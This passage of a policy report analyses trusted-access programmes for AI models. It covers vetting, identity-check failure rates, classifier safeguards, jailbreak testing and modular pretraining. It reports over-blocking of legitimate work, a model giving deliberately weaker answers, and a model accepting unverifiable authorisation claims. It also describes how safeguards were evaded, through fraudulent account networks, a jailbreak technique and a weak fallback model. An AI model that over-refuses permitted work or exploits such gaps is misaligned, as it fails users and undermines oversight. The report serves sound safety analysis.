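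The two tiers resemble Anthropic's Defense Access and Red Team Access, but OpenAI restricts access to its models as well as the permitted work. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red members do, and Blue members have the same safeguards as the public. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and OpenAI must verify the organisation's security setup before enabling it. An independent researcher can therefore get Anthropic's strongest security model for defensive work but not OpenAI's.

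OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do. It considers the results of identity checks, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor resembles Anthropic's reason for choosing the Glasswing partners. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission.

OpenAI's help page for Daybreak does not list acceptable certificates or set a maximum number of users, so it is harder for a small firm to know what would satisfy OpenAI than what would satisfy Anthropic. But an impostor can also use Anthropic's detailed list to learn which documents to obtain. I expect publishing a list to be worth that risk when reviewers can check the documents with whoever issued them, and much less worthwhile when they can't.

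### Programmes for biologists

OpenAI relies more heavily on contracts in biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf, and the proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. The terms cover the organisation's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors insider threats.

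A false statement on the application form is a material breach of contract. If someone misuses an organisation's login, the organisation must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. A university or drug company has money to lose, so it has a reason to supervise its staff. This liability would hardly deter a shell company set up to get access, so OpenAI has to catch such a company when it applies.

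Organisations must also report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. In the worked example, cutting off a stolen login within days removed most of the expected harm, so prompt reports could be very valuable. But the 24-hour limit starts only when the organisation suspects something, and a careful thief may go unnoticed for much longer.

This tier covers OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations that want its most capable biology models must request access to GPT-Rosalind separately. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted services for selected institutions with existing service agreements, and lists biosafety among its considerations. Requiring an existing agreement favours established institutions over new or independent laboratories.

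Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In late August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets life scientists use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and keeps all other safeguards in place. By then the first participants had enrolled, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

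### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The published rules explain what each company asks applicants more clearly than how closely it checks the answers. The table separates facts that a company verifies, or could verify against outside records, from facts it mainly relies on the applicant to provide accurately.

| Programme | Verified, or open to outside checks | Taken mainly on the applicant's word |
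|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business registration; expiry of API keys in the developer console | Description of the security work; multi-factor authentication |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The above, plus accreditations, certificates and CVE credits; number of users in the console | Background checks; company devices; network restrictions; permission for each test |
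| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Managed devices and malware protection; permission for each test |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | Identity and other trust information; security setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Planned work; permission to test each system |
| OpenAI, biology research | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Insider-risk controls; misconduct reporting; day-to-day purpose of the research |

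Anthropic encourages applicants to link to public registries, certificate directories and issuers' pages, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This makes forged credentials harder to use, but does less to stop someone who has a genuine credential and bad intentions.

Permission to test is the most important entry in the right-hand column, because the system owner's agreement is the main difference between a penetration test and a break-in. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, and OpenAI makes authorisation a condition of use. Neither rule requires the owner to confirm permission to the AI company before the model starts work. Vetting was supposed to supply the context missing from a request's wording, but the companies still rely on the requester's word that the owner has agreed.

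A developer could ask for proof that the user controls a system, or for a signed authorisation from its owner, before allowing the riskiest work. That would slow down testers and be awkward for systems with several owners. But for the few teams in the top tiers, it would address the most likely form of abuse more directly than another certificate would.

### Legitimate defenders who are refused or delayed

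Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that is refused access can therefore lose business as well as time. AI companies also have commercial ties to some of the organisations they admit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for instance, were launch partners in Project Glasswing and sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. They would presumably have qualified anyway because so many people use their software, but a smaller rival may find that hard to accept.

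A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, reported being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program that afternoon. The researcher complained that the safeguards took no account of who was asking until after verification. Escape, whose whole platform is offensive security tooling, was also admitted and welcomed the program as a way to use frontier models openly for such work. Both accounts come from applicants who were admitted, so they are poor evidence of how often Anthropic turns legitimate applicants away.

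In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. It offered an appeal form and said it was trying to reduce both errors. At the time, it aimed to decide every application within two business days. The target for Red Team Access is now two weeks, and Anthropic says reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

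Some wrongful refusals are unavoidable when nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 10 of them malicious, and reviewers refuse 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the honest ones. They will refuse 9 malicious organisations and about 500 honest ones, so about 98% of the refusals will be mistakes. Reviewers can reduce the number of wrongful refusals by asking for better evidence, which takes longer, or by accepting weaker evidence, which lets in more malicious organisations.

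For months, biologists had no programme that gave them access to Anthropic's best model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development, because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. The company promised to fix this through trusted access. OpenAI also accepts that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but defends them as a deliberately conservative approach to dual-use science.

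The companies' main answer to defenders who are refused or still waiting is that much security work needs no special approval. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code and repair known flaws, and Claude Security gives Enterprise customers some of what Mythos can find. In August, Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. None of this fully replaces special access for penetration testers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable, the work for which the public models are most restricted.

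## What identity checks prove and how often they fail

An organisation that applies for trusted access can show accreditations, client references and a business history. A person applying alone has much less to show, so OpenAI relies heavily on an identity check. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier for security work, need a paid plan and a hardware login key. OpenAI says they must set up the key before they can start the identity check.

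OpenAI uses the verification company Persona to check applicants' identities. OpenAI's general rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, require an original, unexpired government document showing the applicant's name, date of birth and portrait. Scans, screenshots and digital driving licences don't count. The applicant may also have to take a selfie. The document is evidence that a real person of that name exists, and the selfie helps show that the person holding the phone is the one in the portrait.

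OpenAI has also used Persona to screen new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. This can catch people an authority has already listed, but a criminal with no record will pass. OpenAI considers other signs of risk, such as the condition of the applicant's device, and rejects anyone under 18.

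The hardware key protects the account after approval. It holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes the accompanying account settings, which turn off passwords and account recovery by e-mail or text message. OpenAI's support staff can't restore a lost login either, so an impostor can't get in by deceiving them. Members who switch these protections off can lose their access and have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI eventually gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply.

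The key shows only that the same key is present at each login. A member could give a friend the key and an unlocked laptop, so OpenAI knows who is responsible for an account but not always who is using it.

None of these steps shows what the applicant intends to do. A malicious person with a genuine passport, a matching face and no criminal record can pass all of them without lying.

### Forged documents and similar faces

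The checks also make mistakes about identity itself. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial systems designed to tell genuine identity documents from fraudulent ones. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents and a different one met the target for accepting genuine ones, but none met both.

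Systems that compare a selfie with a document did better. The department tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, and five met all its goals, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Impostors who were demographically similar to the person in the document raised the median system's rate of false matches 11-fold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems rejected genuine users more than half the time.

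These results show how widely products vary, but not how well Persona's works, because the department anonymised the document systems. After an earlier round of tests, the department recommended choosing document checks with error rates below 10%. A check at that limit would stop 90% of forged documents. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that this advice is now in US federal guidelines on digital identity.

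### How many malicious applicants get through

Suppose 100,000 people apply for trusted access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the check, including the risk screening, stops 90% of the malicious applicants and passes 95% of the honest ones. It admits 10 malicious people and 94,905 honest ones, so about 1 in 9,500 admitted users is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 applicants.

Now suppose the developer offers a more powerful model, which attracts more attackers, so that 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants are malicious. The same check admits 100 of them and 94,050 honest people, so about 1 in 940 admitted users is malicious. The check is as accurate as before, but more of the applicants are malicious. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the customers the seller least wants.

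| Malicious applicants out of 100,000 | Share of them stopped | Malicious users admitted | Malicious share of admitted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 1 in 940 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 1 in 9,400 |
| 1,000, half of whom pass with genuine documents | 45% | 550 | 1 in 170 |

To offset a tenfold rise in malicious applicants, the developer has to cut the share it admits from 10% to 1%. In the last row, the check works as well as before against people who use false identities, but stops nobody who applies under their own name. Better forgery detection would hardly help in that case, since 500 of the 550 malicious users admitted have genuine documents.

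The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of malicious people for each honest one:

odds among admitted users = odds among applicants × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

In the first two rows, the fraction is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, so the check improves the odds about 9.5-fold regardless of who applies.

The earlier worked example assumed that 1 in 10,000 members of the public intends harm. If 1 in 1,000 applicants does, verified users are about as likely to be malicious as the public. If 1 in 100 does, they are about ten times as likely to be. A check of this quality makes a trusted group safer per person only if malicious people are less than 9.5 times as common among applicants as among the public. A security programme could plausibly exceed that ratio, because attackers have a strong reason to apply and most of the public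 has none. Security professionals also have a strong reason to apply, which lowers the ratio, but nobody has published a count of either group.

The trusted group is still much smaller than the public, which limits the total number of malicious users. But a developer shouldn't assume that m, the share of users who intend harm, is low just because every user has shown a passport.

### Fictitious customers and anonymous companies

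The 90% in these examples is an assumption. The best measurements of failure rates come from older vetting systems, which researchers and auditors have tested with fictitious applicants.

The largest test concerned shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business. Criminals use them to hide who owns money, so international rules require that authorities be able to trace each company to its real owner. This depends on the firms that set the companies up, which are supposed to collect proof of identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all.

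Findley and colleagues also randomly varied the e-mails to test whether firms were more careful with riskier customers. Some of the consultants came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. Others offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In the international sample, 18.9% of the firms that received an ordinary enquiry demanded certified documents, compared with 14.2% of those offered extra money. Firms offered extra money were also less likely to offer a company without asking for any documents (6.0% instead of 8.7%), so the money seems to have deterred some firms and made others less strict. Telling firms about the rules made them no more likely to comply.

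The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after many countries had tightened their rules, and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline in checks may not be real. On average, a customer would need to approach about ten firms to find one that asked for no identification.

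The 22% figure doesn't apply to AI, because it measures how often sellers fail to ask for identification, and OpenAI requires the check from every individual applicant. The finding about incentives is more relevant. A firm that sells shell companies earns money from each customer and seldom pays for the harm a customer does. An AI company is in a similar position unless it expects lawsuits, regulation or a scandal. Several countries that regulated shell-company sellers had near-perfect records in the first experiment, so it seems outside supervision can work, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly set the standards for their own checks.

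### Undercover applications for radioactive materials

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested the licensing of radioactive materials. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence for a bogus company from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew the application when the examiners said they would visit the company's office.

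The NRC then strengthened its procedures, including visits to unknown applicants. To test the new procedures, GAO set up three more fictitious companies and rented an empty space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials refused two of the licences after visiting. In the third case, an official accepted the investigators' assurances without checking important details and granted the licence. GAO then got commitments from sellers to supply a dangerous quantity of material.

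With one failure in three applications, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence). The failure seems to have come from an incomplete check, since White (2016) explained on the NRC's blog that the officials who refused the licences had followed every step of the procedure. The NRC and the states retrained all their licensing and inspection staff by the end of 2015. When an AI company vets an organisation, a visit or a live call may likewise expose an impostor whose paperwork looks fine. For individuals, there is no obvious equivalent of finding that a company's office is empty.

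GAO tried again from 2020 with five shell companies in four states, according to the NRC. Its investigators used forged copies of a licence to buy radioactive material from two vendors, then refused delivery so that the material was returned safely. The vendors were not required to confirm such a licence with the regulator. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) records that this was still the case in March 2026, ten years after GAO first recommended the requirement.

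This kind of forgery is less of a problem for AI companies, because each keeps its own record of whom it has approved. Even customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud need OpenAI's approval. The process is weaker earlier on, when the applicant presents a passport that another body issued. OpenAI's verification rules mention comparison with official records for businesses, but for individuals they mention only the document and the selfie.

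### Customer checks by DNA suppliers

In 2024, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee about a test of companies that make synthetic DNA. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered hazardous genetic material from 38 suppliers. The customer used a pseudonym and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 (95%) shipped the order (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

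The suppliers broke no law, since no US law regulated their sales. The test measured product screening as well as identity checks, because a supplier could have stopped the order by finding either the customer or the product suspicious. A programme that demands a passport and a selfie would probably have exposed the pseudonym, so a 95% failure rate is too pessimistic for it.

Identity checks would not have exposed the false employer. Esvelt pointed out that the suppliers do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. OpenAI has the same difficulty with independent security researchers. No public register lists the honest ones, so a developer has to judge people by their history and stated purpose.

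### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. The companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

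OpenAI reported a similar problem. As Just Security recounts, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

These cases show how much effort an attacker will make when the reward is large enough, but they don't measure how often identity checks fail, because Anthropic requires government ID for only a few uses. They also support the worry about adverse selection, since a programme that offers special terms to security researchers gives attackers a reason to pose as them. Anthropic found that fraudsters had most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three.

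Anthropic caught the networks mainly by their behaviour. It noticed shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and thousands of nearly identical requests across hundreds of accounts, any one of which might have looked harmless on its own.

An identity check would make this kind of fraud much harder. Under OpenAI's rules a person can verify only one account or organisation, so a network of 20,000 verified accounts would need 20,000 people's documents and, where OpenAI asks for selfies, matching faces. This limit would hinder distillation, which takes a large volume of answers, but not someone who wants one working exploit and needs only one account to get it.

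### The Daybreak Blue verification error

OpenAI's own verification process failed in August 2026. Around 19 August, members of Daybreak Blue began to report that they had lost access and that the website was asking them to verify themselves again, though some had used the programme for more than a month. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set" of users.

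OpenAI later apologised on its help page and said it had corrected an error in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This explanation fits two different failures. OpenAI may have approved people before they had properly passed the check, in which case users it had not fully vetted had a less restricted configuration for days or weeks. Or it may have approved them correctly and then lost or invalidated the results, which would have harmed only honest users. The explanation doesn't include the number of accounts affected.

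Several members wrote that they had followed OpenAI's instructions to reapply and failed. One had three attempts rejected and then could not start another. Support staff told another that they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. People whose second check went smoothly had less reason to post, so the thread isn't evidence of how common this was. But the posts show that the same person can pass the check one month and fail it the next, with no change in intentions.

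The screening example uses fixed rates of 90% and 95% for the check, but in practice one software fault can cause errors for many applicants at once. A developer can limit the damage by rechecking a sample of approved accounts and monitoring what members do after approval.

### Deterrence and bans that last

A defender of identity checks could still argue that counting the impostors who get through misses much of the benefit. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that customer checks also deter people from trying and help investigators trace those who do. It compares the checks to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

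The comparison is imperfect because LoJack worked partly by leaving thieves unsure which cars had it, whereas everyone who applies to Daybreak knows about the check. Applicants may still hesitate to attach their real names to a record of everything they ask. That risk should deter a security consultant with a career to lose much more than an intelligence officer whose government supplied the identity.

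IFP also modelled what happens when only some suppliers check their customers. It found little benefit until more than about half do, because an attacker turned away by one supplier can go to another. The same applies to AI if a competitor offers an equally capable model without checks, although few companies can match a frontier model.

The strongest case for identity checks is that they make bans last. The fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service were easy to replace, but a banned Daybreak member needs a new identity because the old one is already tied to an account. If the developer notices after five attempts and the ban holds, the persistent attacker in the earlier example has about a 5% chance of success instead of 63%. Identity checks therefore lower s, the chance that a malicious user gets effective help, even when they don't change m.

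This benefit depends on someone noticing. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that criminals could hijack a verified account (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*). She thought that relying on a check at entry would give a false sense of security, and recommended watching for abnormal behaviour. Hardware keys have since made hijacking harder, but they don't stop a malicious member who has been verified.

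Developers could also review a customer's publications, employer and professional history. Unlike a passport, these give some indication of whether the customer's stated purpose is plausible. Suppliers have often avoided such reviews because they are slow. A study that IFP cites found that AI assistance cut the cost of a review from $14.04 per customer to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. For 100,000 applicants, the total would fall from $1.4 million to $118,000. But these reviews would favour people with a public record, and many capable security researchers work under pseudonyms or haven't published anything.

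### Privacy and people without the right documents

Applicants give up some privacy to complete these checks. Anthropic also uses Persona, which holds the applicant's ID and selfie on its own systems. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy the images or train models on them. Anthropic may have to disclose the records in response to a valid legal demand, which could matter a great deal to a researcher who studies spyware used by the government they live under. A breach at Persona would also be serious, because applicants can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

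Other people can't complete the check. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI doesn't accept expired documents, temporary paper licences or digital IDs. A refugee whose passport has expired could be an excellent security researcher and still have no way to apply. People with the right documents also need a suitable phone or other camera, a paid plan and a hardware key.

In the first screening example, the check wrongly turned away 4,995 honest people while stopping 90 malicious ones. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on how easily the honest people can get the mistake corrected. Anthropic gives applicants several attempts and then a form for contacting its staff. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

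## How the version for trusted users differs from the public one

Claude Fable, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, and Claude Mythos, the version for vetted users, still share the same weights. In the November versions, Mythos has more permissive safeguards than Fable, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The public and trusted-user versions have the same weights, so training the model to refuse something affects both. Anthropic therefore has to create the difference outside the model, mostly with classifiers that it applies to the public and relaxes for vetted users. It relaxes different classifiers for security teams than for biologists, so "Mythos" refers to more than one configuration.

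At least a year before Mythos, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a system that exempted vetted customers from some classifiers while the company kept monitoring them. Anthropic reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on for a customer it suspected of misuse. When both versions use the same weights, it can do this without retraining the model.

### A request to the public version

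Suppose a penetration tester asks Fable 5.1 to write a working exploit for a flaw in a client's web server. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If the conversation looks related to cybersecurity, the probe passes it to a separate AI model trained as a classifier, which assesses it. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

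Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains how the company trained this classifier. Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated red teams. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

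The tester's request would be flagged under the rules that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July, which sort security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the public classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
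| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a disguised harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

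On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user is told about the switch. This is better for honest users than a refusal. However, an attacker also learns immediately that an attempt has failed, although Anthropic can notice a pattern of repeated failures.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 withholds only the extra help that Fable 5 would give an attacker. Opus 4.8 can still complete all but the hardest high-risk requests, though Axios reported that the fallback is considered safe because the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 could do the same.

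Tests of the unrestricted model indicate roughly how large that extra help is. Anthropic gave three models crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to turn the crashes into exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Claude Opus 5, a public model newer than Opus 4.8, in 131. In a test on 228 open-source projects, the three models found flaws at about the same rate (78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials, respectively), but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4.

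These results support Anthropic's change in September, when it began letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code while still blocking exploits. An attacker gains little from Fable's help in finding flaws if another public model finds them nearly as often.

### The same request to the trusted version

If the tester's firm has Red Team Access, Anthropic's tier for authorised attacks on computer systems, and the tester sends the same request to Mythos, the stronger model answers it. No classifier diverts the request, because that tier permits writing exploits.

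The model still has its trained refusals, but they are a weak barrier against a dishonest tester. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In single exchanges, it also gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Vetting is also least likely to catch a tester who falsely claims to have a client's permission, because the company relies on the tester's word there too.

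Anthropic ran its September security tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and explained that the results reflect what people with cyber access can use. The tiers it introduced in October restored some limits, especially for Defense Access, the lowest tier.

### How often the public safeguards interrupt people

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers security, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation together. In the remaining sessions, Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

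The 5% figure is a much better measure of how often users are inconvenienced than of how well the classifiers prevent misuse. If 1 in 10,000 users is malicious, as in the earlier worked example, and the classifiers flag every one of their sessions, about 499 of every 500 flagged sessions still belong to honest users. A lower rate could mean that the classifiers have become more precise or that they are missing more attacks.

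The rate has gone up and down since June. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension that followed Amazon's discovery, it had a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users complained that the model had got worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog, paddo (2026) recalls that an outside benchmarking firm soon traced the problem to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and that the weights hadn't changed.

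At launch, Anthropic blocked almost every biology question, including ones about lab results and symptoms, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate protected topics from permitted ones, took advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. In August, these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Flagged biology questions now went to Opus 5. Professional work in fields such as virology stayed blocked, so patients, students and doctors benefited most.

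Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It did not give a rate for mistaken blocks. In Anthropic's own results, paddo pointed out, cyber safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

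Anthropic's November figures include a similar comparison on a set of scientific tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is much smaller, but the tasks are different, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards have become more precise.

### How hard the public safeguards are to break

Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent the model single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also had an automated attacker pursue simple offensive tasks over 400 turns, starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models.

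The UK AI Security Institute did better than the other testers, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Soon after the launch, Anthropic said that governments, private firms and its own staff had put in thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had yet found a complete universal jailbreak.

A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is still compatible with a true rate as high as about three per 1,000 hours (95% confidence). If each of the 100 malicious members of the public in the worked example tried for ten hours, together they would match the total hours spent in the bounty. Most would be less skilled than the professional testers, but some might be better funded and more patient. An attacker also needs only one success, which others can then copy until the developer notices.

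Amazon's technique was much narrower. Anthropic argued that it only unlocked work in the safety margin, where the blocked work is mostly harmless. The replacement classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure s, the chance that a malicious user gets effective help by any route.

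Developers and governments had no common way to judge how serious such a discovery was, so Anthropic and several Glasswing partners began to draft one. The draft from Anthropic rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. It considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
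- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

The first criterion can override the rest. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. The rating depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak can become less serious even if the model doesn't change.

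In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the most severe kind, for Fable 5.1. That does not rule out less severe ones, and the company described breaking its safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

The fallback model, which the safeguards switch to, can also be the weak point. paddo noticed that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests on the September release ran on the fallback model. The public version consists of two models and a switch between them, so a tester has to attack all three.

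### Specialist models

OpenAI has gone further in separating its versions. Its Cyber models and GPT-Rosalind, which it reserves for vetted users, have different weights from its public models.

Someone who jailbreaks the public model can get at what it knows but refuses to reveal, but not at anything a separate specialist model learned from additional training. How much this protects the public depends on what the additional training did. If it mostly removed refusals, as it did for GPT-5.4-Cyber, the public model already had the dangerous knowledge.

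Separate weights also need separate safety tests. A stolen copy would be worse too, since the refusals would already be gone.

It is hard to tell which approach produces the better tool for defenders. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on a benchmark of cyber scenarios, but each company's score comes from its own set of tasks.

### Removing dual-use knowledge from the model

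*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third design, which stores dual-use knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can switch off. With those parts off, a public user who got past every classifier would, in principle, find little dual-use knowledge in the model.

The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant texts out of its training data, which is called data filtering. But a developer with five kinds of user would have to train five models, and training even one frontier model is very expensive. The proposed method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), needs only one training run.

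A language model processes text through a stack of layers. GRAM takes one component of each layer, which it calls the core, and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use field. The output is the sum of the core's output and the outputs of whichever modules are on:

output = E₁(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + … + m_N·E_N(x)

Here x is the component's input, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. A vetted virologist would get the virology module, and the public would get no modules.

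For this to work, knowledge of virology has to end up in the virology module during training. The developer first labels the training texts by field. The core and the virology module process each virology paper together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half in the main experiment). For general texts, training adjusts the core, and a random module is also on in a fifth of cases. This teaches the core to work well with or without the modules.

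Roland and colleagues first tested the method on two million synthetic children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dual-use fields. They measured a model's knowledge of a topic by how well it predicted text on that topic. The score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that text equally well. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and data filtering scored 0.96. On one topic that both were meant to remove, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Perfect removal would score zero, but a model trained on many other stories can predict a new kind fairly well.

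They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The four removable fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again did about as well as filtering. When some of the dual-use texts had no labels, it removed far more than filtering did, which matters because nobody can perfectly label text on the scale of the internet.

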